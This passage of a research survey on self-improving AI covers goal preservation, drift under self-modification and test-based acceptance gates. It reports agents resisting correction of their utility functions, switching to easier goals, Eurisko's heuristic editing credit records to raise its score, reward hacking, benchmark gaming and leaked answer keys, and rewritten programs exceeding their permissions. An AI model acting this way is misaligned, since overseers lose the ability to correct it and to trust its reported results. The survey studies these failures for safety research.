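Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment about a computer simulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes. Fallenstein expected the simulation either to break or end up with very different values, or to realise how much confidence each change required and make far fewer. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes with independent risks, each change can have a risk of only about one in ten billion. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that could give that much confidence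 for most of the changes.

Steinhardt thought some kind of reasoning closer to human reasoning than to formal logic would probably be safe enough. Neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein could point to an actual case. Fallenstein acknowledged being unable to describe a realistic self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe any general AI in enough detail.

Much of the disagreement depends on what each check has to establish. If a change only replaces a sorting routine with a faster one, an agent can prove that both give the same results. If its standard is "no worse than my current program" and nothing else reads the routine's code, it may not have to prove that any of its later decisions will be good. Steinhardt's methods suit changes like this. Fallenstein was thinking of the millionth successor in a chain, designed by a much more intelligent machine using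 principles that nobody understands today. The first agent can't check that design, so it needs a general reason to believe that each successor will choose the next one well.

The one-in-ten-billion figure also depends on errors being independent and permanent. If an agent can detect its mistakes and roll most of them back, a much higher risk per change may be acceptable. But rollback does not help if a change damages the agent's ability to recognise mistakes.

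Designers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the gate outside the system, as Amin does with the Lean checker. The designers then have to trust the checker, but the system never has to prove that the checker is reliable. The system can't improve the checker, but this may be acceptable for a long time, since a proof checker can be small and does not need to be intelligent.

The theoretical work still has a purpose. Soares and Fallenstein compare it to the early theory of computer chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching a tree of all possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to search, but the idea helped people understand what practical chess programs were approximating. A theory of trust between idealised agents could do the same for self-improving AI.

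Tests alone may not be enough. For example, researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The design passed in that laboratory, but would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

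## Whether the rewritten agent keeps the same goals

A rewritten agent may reason flawlessly and still pursue something the original agent would not have chosen. Whether such a rewrite counts as an improvement depends on whether we judge it by the original agent's utility function or the new agent's.

Suppose a chess program's utility function gives one point per win, and the program expects to win 60 of its remaining 100 games. It finds a command that would replace this function with one that gives a point for every game, whatever the result. With the new function, it would have no reason to play well and would win perhaps five games by luck.

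| Option | Points by the old function | Points by the function in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 60 | 60 |
| Switch to the easier goal | 5 | 100 |

A gate that used the new function would accept this switch, along with any other switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy. Using the old function would avoid that problem, but the gate would then reject corrections to mistakes in that function, because they would count as losses.

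### The argument that agents protect their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent chooses the action whose predicted results score highest on its utility function.
2. It uses its present function to judge a change of function, because the change has not happened yet.
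3. It can predict that its later self would act on the new function.
4. Those later actions would achieve less by the present function.
5. The change brings no other benefit that makes up for this loss.

The agent therefore declines the change. This argument applies whether or not the goal is a good one. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the argument as a cornerstone of the hope that a friendly AI would stay friendly as it improved itself, but the same reasoning implies that a badly designed AI would resist repair.

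*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the fifth premise can fail when other agents respond to the agent's goals. Suppose a blackmailer can read an AI's code and threatens only AIs that would pay. An AI that rewrites its utility function so that it gives paying a very low value will receive no threats, so the rewrite may be worthwhile even by the standards of its old utility function.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a different objection to the argument. It holds that an agent that abandons a goal is never irrational, because once it has dropped the goal, it is no longer failing to take the means to a goal it has. That may be right about what rationality demands, but a program that maximises expected utility compares its options before the switch, when 60 points beat five. The practical question is whether a given AI makes that comparison.

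### Three ways to judge the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. It values an action by a sum over all later steps $k$,

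$$Q = E\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right],$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves open which utility function $u$ is, and which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points. Ignoring the discount, they would value the chess program's options as follows.

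| Agent | Utility function | Policy it expects to follow later | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever is in force at each later step | Present or future | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 60 | 5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by adopting a utility function that is 1 in every situation, so it replaces its original function. In the worst case, its only goal would then be to survive so that it keeps receiving that value.

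The ignorant agent values both options equally because it expects to keep playing as it does now, whatever it does to its code. It may therefore switch by accident or damage its circuits.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes through time step by step. At each step, installing a policy that would act worse after some possible observation has lower expected value, so an optimal agent installs a different one.

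Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they define its values as expected utility under its original utility function. The more useful results concern the other two agents, which a designer could build by failing to account for self-modification. A theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, while the theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The Gödel machine is a realistic agent because it uses its present utility function to compare switching with not switching.

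The realistic agent preserves the quality of its actions rather than the text of its utility function, which may still change. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) illustrates this with simulations. The agent's best plans included building a successor whose reward for one kind of action was 0.5, 1 or 1.5, but not one whose reward was 2 or more, because that successor would have acted differently.

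### What the theorem assumes

The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on its modifications. This excludes a blackmailer who treats an AI differently after reading its new code. The agent must also know which of its actions modify it. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, and a realistic rover would avoid the rock only if it foresaw the damage.

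The guarantee also covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to. A chess program that never opens with the king's pawn could install a successor that plays terribly after that opening. The flaw would do no harm until someone changed the program's opening moves.

Even when every assumption of the theorem holds, the preserved goal may be the wrong one. If the chess program's utility is the reward that its interface reports, the program could still tamper with the interface so that every game registers as a win. A realistic agent will also resist designers who want to correct its utility function. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning, and one meant to experiment may remove the experiments because they lower its expected utility.

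Designers may be able to remove the resistance to correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for altering a reward function so that the agent has no incentive to avoid goal updates sent through designated channels, without reducing its performance. An extended version also removes this incentive from any new agents that the agent creates. The method does not make a goal correctable if that goal includes self-preservation for its own sake.

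### Small mistakes in choosing actions

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced it with an *ε-optimizer*, an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility. They measured how much worse off the agent could be at step $t$, counting utility from that step onwards, after it had been free to modify itself. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

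$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is the most that any agent could obtain, so an agent that loses that much loses everything. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum is 10. An agent with ε = 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, could lose about 1 by step 23 and all 10 by step 45.

The loss grows because the agent gives little weight to distant steps. A complete collapse that starts at step 45 reduces the value measured at step 1 by $10 \times 0.9^{44}$, or about 0.097. This is within the permitted error of 0.1, so the agent could install a successor that plays well for 44 steps and then resigns every game. Without self-modification, the bound on the loss would stay at ε.

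Mistakes in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With the same discount factor, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether we measure from step 1 or step 1,000,000. The agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong function, so it passes the error on without enlarging it. Wrong beliefs about the world can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65 for an error of 0.01, but neither that limit nor the one for a wrong discount factor grows over time.

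Whether the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about the future, they have lost only ε. But if they added the discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, a collapse at step 45 is as bad for them as one today. A discount factor closer to 1 delays the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% error could not lead to a total loss until step 460.

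Tětek and colleagues prove only what could happen in the worst case. Their agent can change itself in any way, and nobody can correct it afterwards. A typical agent might drift far more slowly, and people who noticed the drift could reverse it. Still, the result shows that being almost rational does not guarantee that an agent will keep its goals.

### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

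An agent can also keep its utility function but damage its ability to learn, including from people's corrections. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* analyses agents that change their own learning methods whenever this immediately raises their utility on the evidence they have. Its central theorem uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of prediction rules is by the largest number of examples that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way.

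Suppose an agent predicts from a single number whether its user will approve of an action. It fits a polynomial to past approvals and refusals, and predicts approval wherever the polynomial is positive. Each time the agent raises the polynomial's degree, its predictions fit the old feedback at least as well as before, so the change can look like an improvement. But polynomials of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d + 1$, and with 20 pieces of feedback, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any pattern of approvals and refusals. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the agent will predict the user's response to the next action correctly.

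The theorem covers every rule the agent could end up using, given how it modifies itself. If the VC dimension of this set of rules is finite, a large enough sample will reliably lead the agent to a nearly best rule, whatever process generates the data. If it is infinite, no sample size can guarantee this.

The proposed remedy is a gate that accepts a new version only if it meets two conditions. The version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and its rules must belong to a family of limited flexibility that the designers chose in advance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that, with high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family reaches 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The guarantee fails if the agent can relax the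 gate, and the three researchers do not claim to have solved the problem of preventing this.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this work to safety training. An edit that improves an agent's performance now can leave the agent less able to generalise from human feedback later, which would make it harder to correct even if it never resisted correction. This is possible, but the theorem does not show that it is common. Without a limit on flexibility, an agent loses a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often learn well even though they are flexible enough to memorise random labels.

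### Goals that are not written down

In all these models, the utility function is a separate object that a rewrite can leave unchanged. A neural network usually has no such object. The same weights produce both its skill and any goals it has, and training adjusts both together.

We could still try to infer a utility function from the network's behaviour, but a useful one has to separate goals from mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that every policy maximises some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest utility to whatever the policy does. By that function, a chess network that stops making a particular blunder has changed its goal. Even among functions that separate goals from mistakes, several may fit the same behaviour. If the side that captures more pieces wins almost all the training games, a network that aims to win and one that aims to capture will play much the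 same moves. Retraining could turn one into the other, and the change would show only in positions that reward a sacrifice.

An agent built around a language model may have a written goal in its prompt, but its memories and weights also affect what it does. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate some of these influences. The experimenter takes an agent whose self-description stresses caution and replaces that description with one that stresses decisive action and few caveats. The agent works under the new description and stores memories, which the experimenter keeps when restoring the old description. If the agent doesn't return to its original behaviour, restoring the written goal was not enough to undo the change.

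Copying an explicit utility function word for word may not preserve a goal either. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes *ontological crises*, in which an agent discovers that its goal refers to concepts that do not match the world. Suppose a delivery agent gets a point whenever a parcel's status is "delivered". Its successor has a more detailed model of the world, in which parcels have no status but can be in a locker, with a neighbour or on a doorstep. Someone has to decide which of these count as delivered, because the old function doesn't specify it.

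Since it is hard to say what a network's goal is, most gates check whether particular behaviour survives an edit.

### Safety failures that survive later edits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested whether programs stayed within their permissions through many generations of edits. The programs must have permission for protected actions, such as writing a file or using a tool. In each generation, a language model received a program and wrote two revisions. It was usually told to make permission checks and other operations more efficient without breaking any rule. The researchers used a separate record of every action to check whether a program had exceeded its permissions, and they did not count a program as correct if it refused all requests.

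One way to save money is to store a permission and recheck it only when the version number on the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed every test. After four generations, the researchers changed the rules so that permission could also depend on how a resource was classified, or on a grant further up the chain that someone could revoke without changing the version number. Of 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then took unauthorised actions. The original programs checked permission on every request and remained correct.

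The failures persisted when the system chose programs by their old test scores. In 48 runs that used parts of two existing frameworks for evolving code, 22 unsafe programs were still in use at the hundredth edit, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. In one run, the system kept choosing a program from the third edit over correct ones from the ninth and thirteenth. Updating the scores at the twentieth edit removed all 22 failures on the original tests by the sixtieth. On new combinations of events, three of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the system kept the old scores.

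These results make it harder to choose a standard for improvement. An agent keeps its goal if it judges rewrites by its old utility function, but a system that judges programs by old tests keeps failures that its designers have since learned to detect.

Unsafe programs could also stay in use when the rules had not changed. Some systems kept the current program running when it and both revisions failed the tests, so a gate can reject every bad proposal and still leave a bad program running. Switching to the correct original solved this in every such case, but that would not work if a rule change had made the original unsafe too. The system would then have to find another version that passes the current tests or pause until it had one.

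Recovery also depended on which program the language model edited. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and allowed six generations of repairs. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the correct original. Most of this difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point.

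Stricter testing made the programs safer but reduced the savings. The largest experiment followed 288 sets of matched programs for 12 generations.

| Rule | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Average saving in running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, with full tests from generation 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, with full tests from generation 4 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Return to an earlier version that passes current tests | 288 | 43.5% |
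| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

The savings exclude the cost of testing. If each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost still fell by about 37%, even with full testing from the start.

The experiments used small programs with exact rules, and the researchers assumed that the tests were correct. In a separate trial with airline and retail customer-service agents, they found no evidence that repeated edits made unauthorised actions more frequent.

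Zhang and colleagues also used the same unchanged language model for all the edits, so the study does not test recursive self-improvement in the full sense. An editor that could rewrite itself might become worse at repairs or at following the rules, and returning to an earlier version of the program would not undo the damage to the editor.

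## What happens when tests replace proofs

Most self-improving systems propose a rewrite, run the changed program on some tasks, and keep the change if the program scores well. This test requires no theory of the program, so it can accept improvements that nobody could prove, but the score is only a proxy and can be misleading.

### Eurisko

An early example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics with several hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. One was to look for extreme examples, which led AM to the prime numbers, because they have only two divisors. After about 200 discoveries, however, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. As Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat realised that heuristics written for set theory did not suit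 the subjects AM had reached. Eurisko therefore treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could test, change and combine them.

Changing heuristics was harder than changing mathematical concepts. AM made small edits to code in the programming language LISP. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that these edits often produced useful mathematics because LISP and mathematics are closely related. The same edits to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. Small edits usually gave a meaningful result only after Lenat divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots. Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled what it did next, but this always caused bugs.

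Each concept in Eurisko had a worth of up to 1,000, which changed as the program ran experiments. Lenat tried the program on Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. The worth of energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour against them. After about 10,000 battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Lenat won the 1981 national championship with it, although nobody had proved that the design was good. He gave Eurisko only about 40% of the credit, because he had encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes.

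In another run, the worth of a new heuristic kept rising even though it did nothing useful. Eurisko recorded which heuristic had created each concept. Johnson reports that the new heuristic looked for the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. It gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries because it could edit the records that determined its score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

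The best-known modern system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new tool for running tests might help a coding agent or confuse the language model that has to use it, and the simplest way to find out is to try it.

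The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive. Every agent has some chance, but agents with high scores and few children have the best chance.
2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
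3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get 200 in total.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The gate in step 5 is very lenient, so test scores matter mainly when the system chooses parents. The best agent in one run had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A gate that required each new agent to outscore its parent would have rejected both, and the system might never have found that best agent.

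After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from existing Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the success rate on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. These features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent 59.5%.

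Scores from the tasks that guide a search can exaggerate the gain, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the score rose from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 percentage points, compared with 16.5 on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, rather than its improved descendants. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other kept only the latest working agent, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than both on each benchmark. Its advantage over the first version suggests that agents better at coding were also better at editing themselves.

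That link may be weak for a particular agent, because an agent with a high score can have poor descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using a measure of an agent's whole line of descent.

In a smaller study, the DGM's developers used it to look for ways to stop language models from making things up. Sakana AI reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that one agent got a high score without solving the problem. A faulty test can make this easier. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that the code of both the DGM and one of its successors accidentally leaked the answer key. The leak does not show that any agent copied answers, but a search for high scores would favour an agent that did.

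### Whether the improver itself got better

A rise in test scores shows that a system has found a better program, but not that it has become better at finding such programs. Three other systems offer more direct evidence about the second kind of improvement. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a short program that improves its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM so that it can rewrite the procedure for proposing edits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research. All three systems leave the weights of their language models fixed.

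| System | What it may edit | What else stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves other programs | The scoring function |
| DGM | The coding agent | The procedure for proposing features, the choice of parents, the tests |
| Hyperagents | The code that solves tasks and the code that proposes edits | The choice of parents, the tests |
| AIDE² | The research agent | The agent that writes the edits, the acceptance rule |

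STOP is the simplest case. Its *improver* takes a program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so it can also take its own code as input. Its score is then the average score of the programs it produces:

$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i)\big).$$

Here $I$ is the improver, $s_i$ is the starting program for task $i$, and $u_i$ is the function that scores programs for that task.

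Average scores on a small pattern-finding task rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then gave one of GPT-4's improved improvers five new tasks, and it did better than the original on all of them. On a standard logic puzzle, its programs scored 75.1%, while those from the original improver scored 21.2%. On a scheduling-like assignment problem, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. STOP had therefore become better at improving other programs, but as the researchers note, this doesn't guarantee that it had become better at improving itself.

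In early trials, the improver's prompt included limits on its use of resources, and later versions dropped them. The researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function. The program could edit the original limits, just as Eurisko could edit its creator slots.

Hyperagents provides the clearest comparison. The system first ran on two jobs, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The researchers then froze the evolved improver and gave it 50 attempts to write a program for a new job, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For comparison, they gave a frozen copy of the original improver 50 attempts too. They also transferred the evolved task-solving code with and without the evolved improver.

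| Improver | Starting program | Gain in marking accuracy after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

The figures are medians of five runs. They come close to meeting the harder test that Dong and colleagues set for recursive self-improvement, because the evolved improver did better than a frozen copy of the old one when both started from the same program. Its additions included a record of past scores and a memory where it noted why earlier changes had failed.

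The gain of 0.62 overstates the difference in skill, though. The original marking program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank in longer runs where the improver could keep changing. After 200 rounds, runs that began with an evolved agent reached 0.64 and those that began with the original reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

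AIDE² produced better research agents but did not establish whether they were also better at improving agents. In an eight-day run, an *outer agent* proposed 99 rewrites of an *inner agent*, which tried to improve code for machine learning and other tasks. The system scored the inner agent's work on hidden data and gave every version the same budget. It accepted seven rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that people had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one.

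Srikanth and colleagues call this run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. But the human-designed agent made every rewrite, so the run could not show whether a better agent would make better improvements. A separate experiment, the "ignition test", replaced the human-designed outer agent with the best inner agent from the first 50 steps. After three runs of 50 steps, the average score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent remained the outer agent.

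The result is inconclusive because scores varied widely between runs. The new agent's average levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, which could mean it found improvements faster. The comparison was also demanding, since the new agent was compared with the human-designed agent rather than the much simpler one from which the run had started. Testing that simpler agent in the outer role could show whether the rewrites had improved the agent's ability to improve, even if it had only caught up with the human design.

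### When an agent writes its own tests

In all of these systems, people supplied the tasks and the scoring. An AI working on an open-ended problem may have to write its own tests, because people can't write a full specification after every change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent controls both the program and the tests.

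The agents wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a set of tests, and the agent could edit both in each of ten rounds. The researchers measured the program's real performance in separate games the agent never saw. These games behaved slightly differently, for instance by sometimes repeating the program's last action.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the final programs for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, scored a perfect 1.00 on the agent's own tests. In the hidden games, they averaged 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human reference. Seven models each attempted all five games, and every final program scored at least 0.70 on its own tests, but 15 of the 35 did worse than random play in the hidden games.

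Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden Breakout score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100% throughout, so the tests did not reveal the drops in score.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden outside check. It plays games with the current program and the proposed one, and rejects the proposal if it is clearly worse. If $b$ is the current program's score, $c$ is the proposed program's score and $\delta$ is the drop that the check allows, it accepts the change when

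$$c \ge b - \delta.$$

After a rejection, the system restores the old program together with its old tests. The agent learns only whether the check accepted the change. The table compares this rule with others for two of the models. It gives the average hidden Breakout score over three runs and half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
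| Accept every change | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.9 ± 0.8 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 8.4 ± 1.4 |
| The program must beat a trivial one | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.4 |
| The program must pass the agent's own tests, or the old version returns | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 13.4 ± 5.8 |
| Hidden outside check | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| Outside check that reveals its scores | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |

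Stricter tests did not help much because they could still measure the wrong thing. For example, an agent can add many demanding tests for slow balls and still have a program that misses fast ones. All six models in this comparison had their highest average with the hidden check, although one did equally well when the check's scores were visible.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each condition had three runs, so the ranges are wide, and the highest average, 35.1 for the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, has a half-range of 26. The number of attempts agents were given also varied across the conditions in the table. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 when the agent ran its own tests and returned to the old version after failures, and 15.4 with the outside check. Most of the gain there came from keeping an earlier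 program when a new one failed, which does not require an outside check.

The games are also simple, and models newer than GPT-5.5 may write better tests. Part of the gap between the two scores came from differences in the hidden games that the agents could not have discovered. This is a fair model of a program that meets unexpected conditions in use, but the agents' tests could still have been reasonable for the game they knew.

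### What no gate can tell from its evidence

The experiments are about particular agents, but Guo and colleagues also give a limit that applies to any gate. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a gate rejects a rewrite that is at least as good as the current program, and let $\beta$ be the probability that it accepts one that is worse. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probability distributions of the evidence that the gate sees in those two cases. Then

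$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad rewrites produce the same distribution of evidence, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

The proof is short. Suppose the gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in some set $A$. Then $\alpha = 1 - P_+(A)$ and $\beta = P_-(A)$, so

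$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big(P_+(A) - P_-(A)\big).$$

The difference in brackets cannot be larger than $\mathrm{TV}$, which gives the result.

For example, suppose the gate's only evidence is whether the agent's own tests pass. If 98% of good rewrites pass and 93% of bad ones do, the distance is 0.05, and the two error rates must add up to at least 95%. A gate that accepts every passing rewrite rejects 2% of the good ones and accepts 93% of the bad ones.

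Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorems depend on a program built to defeat the gate. This inequality also covers ordinary rewrites, and it holds however much computing power the gate has. How much it limits the gate depends on how similar the evidence for good and bad rewrites is, which the mathematics does not determine. If an agent's tests reliably separate good rewrites from bad ones, the inequality allows both error rates to be small.

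More evidence of the same kind may not help. Asking a language model to judge the same rewrite ten times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable only if the model's errors are independent and it is right more often than wrong. Lu points out that repeated agreement is not evidence that either condition holds. A hidden outside check can help because it may reveal a difference that the agent's tests miss.

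The outside check is still only a sample. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted a change that raised the program's score on the check from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered its score in the separate hidden games from 17.6 to 13.8. The check then rejected the next 19 proposals, which prevented larger losses but left the program below its earlier best. As with TRUST's guarantee, small permitted drops could also add up.

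### What a good score certifies

Evidence from new tasks can show that a gain is more than a trick for passing one test. AIDE², for example, made gains in weather forecasting even though the tasks used to select its agents included nothing similar. Proving such a gain would require a theory of how a language model responds to different prompts, tools and memories, and no such theory exists. If we insisted on proof, we would have to give up almost all the improvements these systems found.

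Testing can even improve qualities nobody was selecting for. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to write fast code for graphics chips and scored it on short, isolated speed tests. They then put the code into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speed-up remained. In 55% of 38 cases, the first agent *reward hacked*, meaning it improved the measured score without a matching real gain. The final agent did so in 32%, and the human-designed agent in 39%.

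The researchers found this out only because they ran another test. The score used to select the agents would have looked the same if reward hacking had increased. Similarly, programs in the permission experiments passed every test and then took unauthorised actions when the rules changed.

A score also measures the program as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the parts. AIDE²'s final agent had a rule for avoiding solutions whose high scores were due to luck, but a replay of its runs showed that the rule had never changed a choice. The same agent included a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had marked a solution as failing every test case if it crashed on one. The patch seems to have been a legitimate repair, but if a rewrite can repair the test used to score it, another rewrite might be able to weaken that test.

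Proofs and tests can check different things before a rewrite is accepted. A proof could establish that the rewrite never exceeds its permissions or changes the scoring code, while a benchmark measures whether the rewritten system does better work. The benchmark would cover broad skills that nobody can define exactly, but only on the tasks it samples.

Those tasks also have to change as the system improves. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. If every program scores 100% on a test, for instance, the gate cannot be used to identify the best one. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators have developed a method meant to avoid this limit by letting the agents and their evaluators develop together. A changing evaluator can keep finding differences between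 stronger agents, but it also needs checking, and an agent's own tests are a poor way to check it.

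## Whether improvements build on one another

Even if every rewrite is a real improvement and the agent's goals never change, the agent might end up only a fifth more capable than it was at the start, or it might outdo every human researcher. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps the agent find the next one.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. The first claim is fairly secure, because if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But an explosion requires a long run of further improvements, and Good did not establish how large they would be.

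The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made this gap easier to see. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
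4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a war or a decision not to build these machines. Chalmers defended the third premise by imagining a chain of machines that starts with the first AI+, which is more intelligent than its designers by some amount. If it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much, and each successor can do the same, enough steps lead to AI++.

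The chain depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, the disputed premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the first successor is 10% more capable than its parent, the next one 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the chain builds a better one, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the original.

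### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the dispute as one about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further improvement an agent gets from using its gains to improve itself. He compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.99 others to split but grows if the average is 1.01.

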